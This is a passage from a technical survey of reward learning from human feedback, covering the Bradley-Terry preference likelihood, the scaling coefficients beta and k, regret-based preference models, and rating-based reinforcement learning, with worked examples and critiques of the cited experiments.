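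The Bradley-Terry model estimates $\beta\Delta$, and so how much better one clip is than another, from how often raters prefer the worse clip. If raters prefer clip B to clip A 73% of the time, the best-fitting gap $\Delta$ is $1/\beta$. If they always prefer B, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap is best.

### From ratings to pairs

Besides the 3,267 ordered pairs counted earlier, 99 clips spread evenly over three rating classes form 1,584 pairs within a class, which are ties.

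A researcher who converts ratings into comparisons can discard ties or label them (½, ½). Without the ties, the model can give two "bad" clips very different returns. The (½, ½) label pushes their returns together, even though a rater with only three classes may have put quite different clips in the same class. The label makes more sense when there are many narrow classes.

The conversion also removes the absolute level of the ratings. If a rater calls every clip "good", it produces no ordered pairs, although the ratings contain information about the agent.

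The sizes of the gaps are harder to recover from converted ratings than from real comparisons. If each clip has one rating, the resulting pairs never contradict each other, so there are no errors whose frequency could be used to estimate the size of a gap. Knox and colleagues prove that rewards sometimes cannot be recovered from error-free answers. Their example is a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that yields either −10 or a prize with equal probability. A rater who compares the outcomes always ranks the prize first, the safe result second and the loss last. This ranking is the same whether the prize is 9, which makes the gamble worse than the safe action, or 11, which makes it better. Ratings from several people would add some disagreement, but part of it would come from differences in how they use the scale.

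The pairs are also far from independent, since each of the 99 ratings appears in 66 ordered pairs. If the rater mistakenly puts a clip in the "bad" class, it loses to all 66 clips in the other two classes, and that one mistake enters the likelihood as 66 separate judgements. Estimates that treat the pairs as independent will greatly understate the uncertainty. Researchers should also hold out whole clips for testing, because a random split of the pairs puts the same ratings in both the training and test sets.

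The three clips of the running example produce three pairs: B over A, C over A and C over B. With the returns predicted by the swapped model (0, 1.0 and 0.6) and the narrow model (0, 0.1 and 0.2), the losses are:

| Pair | Swapped, β = 1 | Narrow, β = 1 | Swapped, β = 10 | Narrow, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 0.313 | 0.644 | 0.000 | 0.313 |
| C over A | 0.437 | 0.598 | 0.002 | 0.127 |
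| C over B | 0.913 | 0.644 | 4.018 | 0.313 |
| Mean | 0.555 | 0.629 | 1.340 | 0.251 |

At $\beta = 1$ the swapped model has the lower loss, even though it gets a pair wrong and the narrow model gets none wrong, because its wide gaps on the two easy pairs more than offset the mistake. At $\beta = 10$ the loss on the misordered pair alone is 4.0, and the narrow model has a much lower loss. The two models have equal loss at a $\beta$ of about 2.6. Christiano and colleagues' 10% allowance would reduce the difference at $\beta = 10$, giving losses of 0.940 for the swapped model and 0.287 for the narrow one.

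The choice of units can therefore still determine the result when a likelihood replaces squared error. As with RMSE, the remedy is to give each model its best scale before comparing them. The swapped model's mean loss reaches its minimum of 0.520 at a $\beta$ of about 1.9, while the narrow model's loss approaches zero as $\beta$ grows. When Knox and colleagues compare two theories of how people choose, they fit a separate scaling factor for each. Counting correctly ordered pairs also avoids the problem, since the count does not depend on $\beta$.

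### When the scale is not free

The coefficient matters whenever something else fixes the size of the rewards. The commonest example is a penalty on the weights. For a linear reward model, let $w = \beta\theta$ be the product that the comparisons determine. The penalty is then

$$\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2 = \frac{\lambda}{\beta^2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Raising $\beta$ tenfold therefore weakens the penalty a hundredfold, so tuning both is redundant. Christiano and colleagues adjust their penalty during training to keep the loss on held-out answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss, which should offset much of the effect of a badly chosen $\beta$. Stopping training early acts much like a penalty. With plain gradient descent from zero, a tenfold increase in $\beta$ changes $w$ as much as a hundredfold increase in the learning rate. Knox and colleagues add that the coefficient is useful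 when the loss contains another term that depends on the size of the rewards, because changing $\beta$ alters the assumed noise without changing that term.

A bound on the reward more directly limits the probabilities the model can assign. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) limits the network's output at each step to between −1 and 1. If two clips differ in a single step, such as one in which a robot drops an object, their returns can differ by at most 2. The model can then assign the correct answer a probability of at most 73% with $\beta = 0.5$, but 99.8% with $\beta = 3$. When clips differ at many steps, their returns can differ by much more, so a low $\beta$ mostly limits how much the model can learn from brief events.

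In their experiments, Xie and colleagues set $\beta$ for the Bradley-Terry baseline to 0.5 for tasks in which a robot hand turns an object, 10 for balancing a pole on a cart and 3 for all other tasks. In the hand tasks, they also add a fixed reward for keeping the fingertips close to the object, so $\beta$ affects how large the learned part of the reward has to be relative to this term. Their weight penalty is another reason $\beta$ is a real modelling choice in these experiments.

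Their own method, batch cutting, takes answers in small batches and discards reward models that contradict more than a set share of a batch. It does not use a probability model of the rater. On a walking task with correct answers, batch cutting scored 459 and the baseline scored 444. When the researchers reversed 30% of the answers at random, batch cutting fell to 417 and the baseline to 277.

This result doesn't show that the Bradley-Terry likelihood is fragile in general. The reversals were equally common on easy and difficult pairs, whereas the plain formula assumes that mistakes on easy pairs are rare. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers is designed for such errors, and assuming random answers 60% of the time would describe a 30% reversal rate exactly. The baseline didn't include this allowance, while batch cutting used the true error rate in the main experiments.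 A later test suggests that batch cutting can tolerate some error in the assumed rate, because assuming 30% when the true rate was 20% made little difference.

Researchers who simulate raters know the true reward but must decide how noisy the answers should be. If returns differ in size between two tasks, the same $\beta$ can make answers almost random on one and almost perfect on the other. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, rescale the reward behind their simulated answers until the mean probability of a preference is 0.9. The simulated rater then contradicts the reward on about one in ten pairs of the trajectories used for the scaling.

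This makes tasks in pandemic policy, insulin dosing and traffic control more comparable than a common $\beta$ would. But the same average can come from a rater who is 90% reliable on every pair or from one who is certain about 80% of the pairs and guesses on the rest. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also try raters who never err. In that case they look for any weights consistent with all the answers. This corresponds to an infinite $\beta$, and no such weights exist if two answers contradict each other.

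In the remaining case, a reward model learns from several kinds of feedback. If people both compare clips and demonstrate the task, the data determine two products, $\beta_{\text{comparison}}\hat r_\theta$ and $\beta_{\text{demonstration}}\hat r_\theta$. A researcher can set one coefficient to 1 by choosing the unit of reward. The second coefficient then measures how reliable its kind of feedback is relative to the first. Setting both to 1 assumes that people demonstrate the task exactly as reliably as they compare clips.

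### Fitting the coefficient to people

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, measured the effect of using the wrong $\beta$. An agent moved through a grid of 100 squares in four colours, and the reward for each step depended on the square's colour. The vector of four rewards always had length 1, which fixed the scale and so gave $\beta$ a definite true value. The researchers calculated the probability of each of 1,000 candidate reward functions given the feedback, rather than training a network, and the agent acted on the average.

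The feedback is of three types. In a demonstration, the person steers the agent. In a comparison, the person chooses between two trajectories. In an emergency stop, the person watches a trajectory and chooses when to end it. All three use the same kind of formula, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of $\beta$ times that choice's value. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

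To estimate $\beta$, Ghosal and colleagues told the person which reward function to pursue and collected feedback on it. This left $\beta$ as the only unknown, and they chose the value that made the answers most probable. In simulations, five answers for each of four known rewards were enough to estimate $\beta$ with an average error of about 0.05. They then collected five more answers about an unknown reward and compared the results of using the fitted $\beta$, the true $\beta$ and a default of 1.

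Measured by regret, the share of achievable reward that the agent missed, the fitted value performed about as well as the true one. The default did much worse when the simulated people were noisier than it implied, but it lost little when they were more reliable. Overestimating $\beta$ was therefore far more harmful than underestimating it. Underestimating $\beta$ also noticeably increased the squared error of the inferred rewards, but this usually did not change what the agent did.

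A high $\beta$ is dangerous because it makes mistakes very improbable under the formula. Suppose one clip's true reward is 0.5 higher than another's, and the person picks the worse clip. Under the true reward, this answer has a probability of 38% if $\beta$ is 1, but only 0.7% if $\beta$ is 10. A single mistake can therefore nearly rule out the correct reward function. Ghosal and colleagues prove that the probability of a mistaken choice under the true reward shrinks at least exponentially as $\beta$ rises, and they argue that the agent also grows more confident in what it has inferred.

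Contrary to a proof they offer, a low $\beta$ is not always safe even with a perfect rater. The proof concludes that no candidate is then more probable than the true reward, whatever $\beta$ is, but it leaves out the denominator of the formula. If the true reward separates two clips by 0.1 and another candidate separates them by 1 in the same direction, the second candidate makes the correct answer more probable at every $\beta$ above zero. With many varied pairs, such effects tend to cancel out, and in the grid no candidate could benefit from its overall size. A neural network has neither safeguard by default. In the three-clip example, $\beta = 1$ selects the model with the wrong order even though the rater's answers are perfectly consistent.

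People's errors also follow patterns that no value of $\beta$ describes. Ghosal and colleagues simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted, who focused on the most intense moments, or who were too optimistic or pessimistic. Fitting $\beta$ helped with the first two biases but not with optimism. For demonstrators with both of the first two biases, average regret was 0.37 with the default $\beta$, 0.11 with the fitted $\beta$ and 0.05 with a perfect model of the biases. In a further test with short-sighted demonstrators, using an assumed $\beta$ instead of a fitted one did less harm when the assumed value was 0.5 rather than 1, and more harm when it was 5.

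The coefficient also affects whether an agent should ask a person for a demonstration or a comparison. A demonstration is a choice among a great many possible trajectories, so it reveals a lot about the reward if the person is skilled. If the person is a noisy demonstrator, most of their demonstrations reveal little, and a well-chosen comparison is more informative. An agent that assumes the same $\beta$ for demonstrations and comparisons can keep asking for demonstrations from someone who is bad at giving them.

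In a user study, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations difficult by having the agent move six times a second and keep sliding if the person did not press a key. For each reward function, they fitted $\beta$ to the person's feedback on the other four. Compared with the default of 1, fitting $\beta$ improved the results for demonstrations ($p = 0.02$) and for an agent that chose between the two types of feedback ($p = 0.0001$). It made no significant difference for comparisons alone ($p = 0.34$), because people answered them almost perfectly.

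The study had 35 trials but only seven participants, so the p-values are probably too small if they treat the trials as independent. The evidence that fitting $\beta$ helps a reward model trained only on comparisons comes from simulation. The procedure also requires people to pursue a reward function they are given, which is easy with coloured squares and much harder with something like the quality of a backflip. When calibration is impossible, Ghosal and colleagues recommend underestimating $\beta$ rather than overestimating it. This is sensible for noisy raters, provided that the candidate reward functions are on a common scale.

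### Do people judge the sum of rewards?

Everything so far assumes that people judge a clip by the total reward within it. Knox and colleagues argue that people also consider where the clip starts and ends. One of their examples compares two clips. In the first, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the second, a car escapes a likely crash with a scrape. The first clip contains more reward, since nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

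They propose that people judge clips by regret, meaning how far the agent's decisions fall short of the best possible ones. This is a different use of the word from Ghosal and colleagues' measure of an agent's performance. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret}(\tau) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \bigl[G(\tau) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\bigr]$$

where $G(\tau)$ is the sum of rewards in the clip and $V^*(s)$ is the most reward that an agent can still collect from state $s$. The probability of preferring a clip is again a logistic function, now of the difference in regret.

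Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and a van starts five steps from its goal, so $V^*$ is −5. In one clip, the van drives two steps towards the goal and ends where $V^*$ is −3, so its regret is 0. In the other, it drives two steps away and ends where $V^*$ is −7, so its regret is 4. Both clips have a total reward of −2. The summed-reward model therefore gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, while the regret model gives the first a 98% chance.

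To test the two models, Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them a delivery game with rewards expressed in dollars. After excluding participants who had not understood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more, with rank correlations of at least 0.3. The regret model was clearly better than summed reward on held-out answers, but neither predicted individual answers well. The mean loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing, which correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the answer the person gave.

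With roughly 20 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always did, though the regret model usually scored slightly higher. These results include extra pairs selected to help the summed-reward model. Without those pairs, that model produced policies worse than acting at random.

The regret model also has theoretical advantages. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited preferences based on regret always identify a reward function with the same optimal behaviour as the true one, even if raters never make mistakes. Adding a constant to the reward at every step now affects the preferences too, because it changes which actions are optimal and hence the regret. However, the model requires more computation, because the value $V^*$ depends on the reward function being learned and so changes with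 every update. In their experiments, Knox and colleagues approximated $V^*$ using a linear reward and a set of policies prepared in advance, and they leave tests with deep networks to future work.

Their participants knew the rewards and had played the game, so they could tell a good position from a bad one. A rater who doesn't know the task cannot judge regret this way. Instructions may also matter. Christiano and colleagues told their raters to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to consider only events they saw in it, which is close to asking for summed reward. Even so, in the driving game Enduro, raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking another car, although the score depends on passing it. This is what one would expect if people partly judge clips by what is about to happen. The agent trained on their choices did better than one trained by the same algorithm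 on the real score.

The two models coincide when actions have predictable results and both clips begin in the same state and run to the end of the episode, because the starting values are equal and no future reward remains. The objection therefore applies mainly to short clips cut from the middle of longer behaviour, the kind Christiano and colleagues showed their raters.

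## Rating-based reinforcement learning and its likelihood for rating classes

Converting ratings into pairs discards their absolute level and counts one mistaken rating many times. White and colleagues, who presented rating-based reinforcement learning at AAAI in 2024, still use a likelihood objective but apply it to each rating directly. They model the rater by converting a single clip's predicted return into a probability for each rating class.

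### From a predicted return to class probabilities

A predicted return can be any number, while the rater's answer is one of $n$ classes. To connect the two, White and colleagues first add up the discounted rewards in each clip to get its predicted return $\hat G_\theta(\tau)$. They then rescale the returns so that the lowest in the set $X$ of rated clips becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

$$\tilde G(\tau) = \frac{\hat G_\theta(\tau) - \min_{\tau' \in X}\hat G_\theta(\tau')}{\max_{\tau' \in X}\hat G_\theta(\tau') - \min_{\tau' \in X}\hat G_\theta(\tau')}$$

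The next step divides the range from 0 to 1 into classes with boundaries $0 = B_0 \le B_1 \le \dots \le B_n = 1$, so that class $i$ occupies the interval from $B_i$ to $B_{i+1}$. Nobody chooses these boundaries by hand. The method sorts the $N$ normalised returns from $\tilde G_{(1)}$ to $\tilde G_{(N)}$ and places each boundary so that the number of clips below it equals the number the rater put in the lower classes. If the rater put $N_i$ clips in classes below $i$, then

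$$B_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\tilde G_{(N_i)} + \tilde G_{(N_i+1)}\bigr)$$

Suppose a rater calls seven of ten clips bad, two neutral and one good. $B_1$ then falls halfway between the seventh- and eighth-lowest returns, and $B_2$ halfway between the ninth and tenth. For a more lenient rater who calls only two clips bad, $B_1$ falls between the second and third. If no two returns are equal, the model puts the right number of clips in each class, but it may choose the wrong clips.

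This avoids squared error's assumption that ratings are equally spaced, which is awkward because "good" may cover a wide range of returns and "neutral" a narrow one. It doesn't help when raters with different standards contribute to the same dataset, because the same boundaries apply to all of them.

The last step gives each class a probability:

$$Q_\tau(i) = \frac{e^{-k(\tilde G(\tau) - B_i)(\tilde G(\tau) - B_{i+1})}}{\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} e^{-k(\tilde G(\tau) - B_j)(\tilde G(\tau) - B_{j+1})}}$$

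The product of the two brackets is negative when the return lies between the class's boundaries and positive when it lies outside them. Because of the minus sign in front, the class that contains the return gets the highest probability. The coefficient $k$ stands for how noisy the human labels are, and sets how strongly the probability concentrates on that class. The loss is the cross-entropy, where $c(\tau)$ is the class the person chose:

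$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau \in X} \log Q_\tau\bigl(c(\tau)\bigr)$$

In the running example, the rater put one clip in each class. The swapped model's returns for A, B and C are 0, 1.0 and 0.6, which already run from 0 to 1. Sorted, they are 0, 0.6 and 1.0, so the boundaries are 0.3 and 0.8. The narrow model's returns of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 rescale to 0, 0.5 and 1, with boundaries at 0.25 and 0.75. The table uses $k = 30$, which White and colleagues use in an illustration.

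| | Swapped model | Narrow model |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised returns of A, B, C | 0, 1.0, 0.6 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| Boundaries $B_1$, $B_2$ | 0.3, 0.8 | 0.25, 0.75 |
| Probability of "bad" for A | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| Probability of "neutral" for B | 0.015 | 0.993 |
| Probability of "good" for C | 0.015 | 0.996 |
| Mean loss | 2.81 | 0.005 |

The swapped model scored better than the narrow model on both RMSE and the Bradley-Terry likelihood with $\beta = 1$, because the narrow model's returns were so close together. The narrow model scores much better on the rating likelihood. Multiplying all the returns by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change the rating probabilities, so the narrow model does exactly as well as one that outputs 0, 1 and 2.

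### The link to Bradley-Terry

The rating formula looks quite unlike the Bradley-Terry model, but multiplying out the exponent shows that they are close relatives:

$$-k(\tilde G - B_i)(\tilde G - B_{i+1}) = -k\tilde G^2 + k(B_i + B_{i+1})\,\tilde G - kB_iB_{i+1}$$

The squared term is the same for every class, so it cancels between the numerator and the denominator of $Q_\tau(i)$. Only terms that are linear in the return remain. Subtracting the exponent of class $i-1$ from that of class $i$ gives the log-odds between neighbouring classes:

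$$\log\frac{Q_\tau(i)}{Q_\tau(i-1)} = k\,(B_{i+1} - B_{i-1})\,\bigl(\tilde G(\tau) - B_i\bigr)$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of preferring one clip to another are $\beta$ times the difference in their returns. Here, the boundary between two classes replaces the other clip, and $k$ times their combined width replaces $\beta$. A rater deciding between "neutral" and "good" behaves as if comparing the clip with an imaginary one on the boundary. For clip C in the swapped model, the log-odds of "good" over "neutral" are 30 × 0.7 × (0.6 − 0.8) = −4.2, or odds of about 1 to 67.

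With only two classes, the combined width is 1 and the formula becomes

$$Q_\tau(\text{good}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\tilde G(\tau) - B_1)}}$$

which is the Bradley-Terry formula with $\beta = k$ and a boundary in place of the second clip.

Rating-based and comparison-based learning differ more in their data than in their formulas. With ratings, the rater sees one clip at a time, and the loss has one term per clip instead of one per pair. If the rater mistakenly calls a clip "bad", the loss gains only one wrong term, and one or two class boundaries shift by one place in the sorted list. Researchers still convert ratings to comparisons when they want to train comparison-based methods. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses strict comparisons built from six people's ratings of one simulated robot and seven people's ratings of another.

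Raters judge each clip on its own, but the loss depends partly on other clips. Each boundary is the average of two other clips' returns, and the normalisation depends on the highest and lowest returns in the dataset. White and colleagues' point that their model assigns probabilities without comparing a clip to other clips is therefore less true of the loss than of the rating task. The loss trains the reward model to capture a clip's standing among the rated clips rather than its absolute quality.

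This weakens one of the main arguments for ratings, that they let a person report that every clip they see is bad. Suppose a rater with two classes calls every clip bad. White and colleagues give an empty class an interval of zero width, which puts the boundary at 1. The clip with the highest predicted return then has a 50% probability of being "good" whatever returns the model predicts, and the loss falls as the other returns move away from it. Training therefore makes one clip look far better than the rest, although the rater gave them all the same rating. If the rater calls every clip good, training makes one clip look far worse. The level of the ratings becomes useful only once the dataset contains more than one class.

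Normalising by the highest and lowest returns also makes the loss sensitive to outliers. Suppose the narrow model predicts a return of 2 for a fourth clip, which the person called good. This is ten times the return it predicts for clip C. The normalised returns of A, B and C become 0, 0.05 and 0.1. The predicted returns still order the clips correctly, but at $k = 30$ the probability of "bad" for A falls from 0.996 to 0.49, and that of "neutral" for B from 0.993 to 0.41.

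### Clips in the same class

The lowest class is most probable at a return of 0, because its log-odds over the neighbouring class keep rising as the return falls. By the same reasoning, the highest class is most probable at 1. In the illustration with $k = 30$, which has five classes of equal width, the lowest class has a probability of 0.76 at its midpoint and 0.92 at 0. The classes in between are most probable roughly in the middle of their intervals. White and colleagues say this of classes in general, and Kharyal and colleagues likewise describe the loss as drawing the returns in each class towards the midpoint, but these descriptions are not right for the lowest and highest classes.

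Training therefore pushes bad clips towards the bottom of the range and good ones towards the top, and draws neutral clips together somewhere in between. If the rater called two clips neutral, but one was almost bad and the other almost good, the loss is still lower when the model gives them nearly the same return. White and colleagues acknowledge that their method may learn a less refined reward than comparisons do, because it is not designed to distinguish clips in the same class. They suggest using ratings first to learn a rough overall reward quickly, then refining it with comparisons. Kharyal and colleagues prove that the person's true reward function need not minimise this loss.

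### Simulated ratings and one expert

White and colleagues first tested the method on two simulated robots, Walker and Quadruped, with a program in place of the rater. The method and the comparison-based baseline each received 1,000 labels for Walker and 2,000 for Quadruped. Both selected the clips or pairs of clips on which several reward models disagreed most. To produce ratings, the program divided the range of possible clip rewards into $n$ equal parts.

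On Walker, more classes gave better results, and ratings with five or six classes beat comparisons. On Quadruped, performance declined as the number of classes rose, and ratings with two or three classes beat comparisons. These results are averages over ten runs.

White and colleagues suspect that the program's thresholds caused the decline on Quadruped. The thresholds do affect what an agent can learn from early in training. With two classes, a clip must reach half the range to be rated good, so nearly all of an untrained agent's clips will be rated bad. With six classes, a clip leaves the lowest class once it reaches a sixth of the range. This would explain why more classes helped on Walker, but by the same reasoning they should also have helped on Quadruped, where they hurt. The experiment shows that ratings can compete with comparisons when the number of classes suits the task, but it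 doesn't provide a rule for choosing that number in advance.

The work per label also differed, since a comparison covers two clips and a rating covers one. With the same number of labels, the baseline had twice as many clips to learn from, which makes the wins for ratings somewhat more impressive. But the program never made a mistake or changed its standards, and those are the main worries about human ratings.

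One of the researchers then rated clips of Cheetah, a simulated running robot, using every number of classes from two to eight. Agents trained with three to seven classes did better than those trained with two or eight. White and colleagues explain that a rater struggles to attach a meaning to each class when there are many, and so becomes inconsistent. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from three runs per setting and a single rater who had helped design the method.

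### The study with twenty people

For their main test with people, White and colleagues recruited 20 participants who weren't familiar with the simulated robots. Seven worked on Cheetah, seven on Swimmer and six on Hopper. Participants first watched examples of good and bad behaviour. Each then spent 30 minutes rating clips of one to two seconds and 30 minutes comparing them, with the two tasks in random order and a ten-minute break between them.

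The rating scale had only two classes, so the rating likelihood was the simple logistic formula, and the study tests whether people do better judging one clip at a time than two. It provides no evidence about scales with more classes, which are the reason for having a multi-class formula.

On Cheetah, agents trained on ratings performed about as well on average as agents trained on comparisons, and on Swimmer they did better. The Cheetah average includes one participant whose ratings produced an agent with a final reward below −10, while every other Cheetah agent finished above zero and most finished above 20. White and colleagues suggest that some participants may not have understood the task. They therefore also averaged over only the three best participants for each robot, and found that the agents trained on ratings consistently did better.

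The second analysis deserves less weight because picking the best three of seven by their results leaves only three runs per method and hides the failures that someone planning to use untrained raters would want to know about. White and colleagues also had one of their group act as an expert rater. With this rater, ratings beat comparisons on both robots, but there was only one run for each combination of robot and method.

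Participants working on Hopper had to teach it a backflip, for which the simulator has no reward, and both methods produced one. White and colleagues judged from videos of the best agents that the backflip learned from ratings was closer to what they had in mind. They report no significance tests for any of these results, which are stronger evidence that ratings are about as good as comparisons than that ratings are better.

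### Speed and effort

Ratings have a clearer advantage in speed. Participants averaged 14.03 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. The difference was largest on Cheetah, where a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating. White and colleagues attribute this mainly to pairs of clips that looked very similar.

Comparisons covered more clips per minute, though, since 8.7 comparisons involve 17.4 clips. Ratings took less time per answer only because each one requires a single clip instead of two.

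More answers a minute also doesn't always mean more information. An answer with two options carries at most one bit, and less if one option is more likely than the other. If 90% of the clips are bad, a two-class rating carries 0.47 bits on average, so 14.03 ratings a minute provide about 6.6 bits, while comparisons could provide up to 8.7 bits a minute. If answers are error-free and pairs are evenly matched, ratings lose their advantage once about 85% of them fall in the same class. A third or fourth class would raise the limit if raters used it and didn't slow down much.

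After each half-hour session, participants filled in a questionnaire about their effort, and at the end they compared the two tasks directly. They found comparisons more demanding and difficult than ratings, and felt more insecure and discouraged making them. They also thought they had done better with ratings. But they liked both methods equally. One participant preferred comparisons because they were more challenging, and White and colleagues conclude that the question about liking is less informative than the others.

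Kharyal and colleagues measured how demanding it is to rate on finer scales with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. Their eight participants rated 100 clips for one or both of two robots. On a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high), the average workload was 2.05 and the average mental demand 2.29. This suggests that choosing among more than two classes is still easy, but the participants did no comparisons, so we can't tell from these scores whether rating is easier than comparing. A low workload also doesn't guarantee accurate ratings, because someone who rates quickly and without much thought may report a very low workload.

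### Unbalanced classes and tired raters

White and colleagues name unbalanced classes as a limitation of their method and expect that correcting the imbalance would improve their results. An agent produces mostly bad clips early in training and mostly good clips later, so a long run can leave the dataset dominated by one class. Imbalance is less of a problem for pairwise comparisons, because a rater can often prefer one of two bad clips to the other.

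Raters can also become inconsistent as they get tired or lose concentration. White and colleagues leave measuring and remedying this to later research. The boundaries adapt to the proportion of ratings in each class across the whole dataset, but not to a rater who is strict in the first ten minutes and lenient in the last ten. Two identical clips from different parts of the session can then have different ratings, and no reward model can give both ratings a high probability.

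### Use by other researchers

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) adopted the rating likelihood in *Uni-RLHF*, a shared platform for experiments with human feedback. The platform has an annotation interface for five kinds of feedback, datasets collected from about 100 paid crowd workers, and reference implementations of training methods. For ratings, the interface offers the labels "good", "bad" and "average", and the paper's appendix gives the loss of White and colleagues as the training loss.

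Yuan and colleagues report no results for rating feedback, and none of the 30 datasets they list contains ratings. They concentrated on comparisons, which they considered widely applicable and easy to teach to crowd workers. On three simulated driving tasks, agents trained on crowd workers' comparisons succeeded 71% of the time on average, compared with 70% for agents trained on a carefully designed reward. This result is encouraging for human feedback in general, but it is not evidence for the rating likelihood.

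The loss printed in their appendix omits the coefficient $k$ and the minus sign in the exponent, presumably by mistake. As printed, it makes the class that contains a clip's return the least probable one, so anyone implementing it should also check it against the original.

Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), a separate group, provide experimental evidence in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*. They replaced the human rater with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which rated a robot's behaviour by comparing images of it with a written description of the task. They fixed $k$ at 1 and computed the normalisation and boundaries separately for each training batch.

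The original loss was often unstable in this setting, even when the ratings were reasonable. Early in training, "bad" ratings dominated, and many batches contained only one class. These batches provided no sensible way to place the boundaries, and the reward model tended to predict the most common class for every clip. Luu and colleagues corrected this by including clips from every class in each batch and weighting the classes by frequency.

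They also replaced the cross-entropy with the mean absolute error between the predicted probabilities and the label. For a clip in class $c$, this error is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\bigl|\mu_\tau(i) - Q_\tau(i)\bigr| = 2\bigl(1 - Q_\tau(c)\bigr)$$

where $\mu_\tau(i)$ is 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others. The cross-entropy grows without limit as the probability of the given rating approaches zero, but this error never exceeds 2. A rating that flatly contradicts the model also has little influence on its next update, with the same benefit and cost as the 10% allowance for random answers in the Bradley-Terry model.

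On three simulated tasks with a robot arm, changing the error measure gave the largest improvement over the original method. Balancing the batches helped particularly with sweeping a puck into a hole and opening a drawer. Two rating classes worked best for the puck, which is either in the hole or not, and three for the drawer, which can be partly open. Both choices did better than four classes. Each result averages only three runs, but the results are consistent with White and colleagues' view that the right number of classes depends on the task.

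With both corrections, the method beat every other tested reward-learning method on six of seven tasks or task groups. One of those methods used the same number of queries to Gemini but requested comparisons instead of ratings. It did about as well on the drawer task but much worse on most of the others, especially the household tasks, which were limited to 75 queries each. Luu and colleagues attribute the difference to ratings containing more information than comparisons. But their rating method also used a more robust loss and balanced batches, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of using ratings.

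## What the coefficient k does in the rating likelihood

Researchers who train with the rating likelihood use values of the coefficient $k$ that differ by a factor of 30. Luu and colleagues set it to 1. Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried values from 0.1 to 10 and advise staying near 1. But the same six researchers used $k = 30$ in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, without giving a reason. White and colleagues also illustrate the formula with $k = 30$.

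### Why the network cannot absorb k

In the Bradley-Terry model, a network can often cancel a change in $\beta$ by rescaling its rewards. It cannot cancel a change in $k$ this way, because the rating likelihood normalises the predicted returns. The worst and best clips are always one unit apart, so $k$ has a definite meaning relative to that distance.

A low $k$ therefore limits how confident the model can be. With two classes and a boundary at 0.5, the best clip has a return of 1, and its probability of being "good" is $1/(1+e^{-k/2})$. This is 0.62 at $k = 1$ and 0.993 at $k = 10$. Moving the boundary raises the limit for one class and lowers it for the other, but at $k = 1$ neither limit can exceed 0.73.

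When one class dominates the data, a low $k$ can favour a worse reward model. Suppose a rater calls 90 of 100 clips bad and 10 good. If the network gives every bad clip a normalised return of 0 and every good clip a return of 1, the boundary is at 0.5 and the mean loss at $k = 1$ is 0.47. If the return of one bad clip then rises to 1, the boundary also moves to 1. This makes the rating "bad" more probable for the other 89, and the mean loss falls to 0.36. At $k = 30$, the same change raises the mean loss from almost zero to 0.08. Training can find the worse solution only if the code differentiates through the boundary. If the code treats the boundary as a constant, training pushes that clip's return back down.

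### How hard each rating pulls on a clip

The gradient of the log-probability shows what a rating does to a clip's predicted return. Let $s_i = B_i + B_{i+1}$ be the sum of a class's two boundaries, which is twice its midpoint. With the boundaries held fixed,

$$\frac{\partial \log Q_\tau(i)}{\partial \tilde G(\tau)} = k\Bigl(s_i - \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} Q_\tau(j)\,s_j\Bigr)$$

Kharyal and colleagues print a longer version of this derivative. The short form and the consequences that follow are fresh algebra, not published results.

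The sum on the right is the average of $s$ over all the classes, weighted by the model's probabilities. A rating raises the clip's return if the chosen class lies above that average and lowers the return if the class lies below it. The table gives the gradient for each possible rating of a clip with a normalised return of 0.9, using three classes of equal width.

| Rating of the clip at 0.9 | k = 1 | k = 30 |
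|---|---|---|
| Good | +0.55 | +0.19 |
| Neutral | −0.11 | −19.8 |
| Bad | −0.78 | −39.8 |

At $k = 30$, the model is almost certain that this clip is good. A rating of "good" barely changes its estimate of the clip, while a rating of "neutral" or "bad" lowers the estimate sharply. At $k = 1$, the model gives the three classes probabilities of 0.41, 0.35 and 0.24. A rating of "good", which agrees with the model's prediction, then raises the estimate almost as much as a rating of "bad" lowers it. A rating of "neutral" changes the estimate very little, even though the model puts the clip in a different class.

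The overall size of these numbers matters less than their proportions, because White and colleagues' code uses the Adam optimiser, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradients and so largely cancels the leading factor $k$.

As $k$ approaches zero, all classes become equally probable and the weighted average becomes a plain mean, $\bar s$. The gradient is then $k(s_i - \bar s)$ whatever the clip's return, so the loss is nearly linear in the return. It mainly rewards the network for giving higher returns to clips with higher ratings. Because the gradient does not shrink as returns become more extreme, the loss keeps pushing the returns of the top-rated clips towards 1 and those of the bottom-rated clips towards 0.

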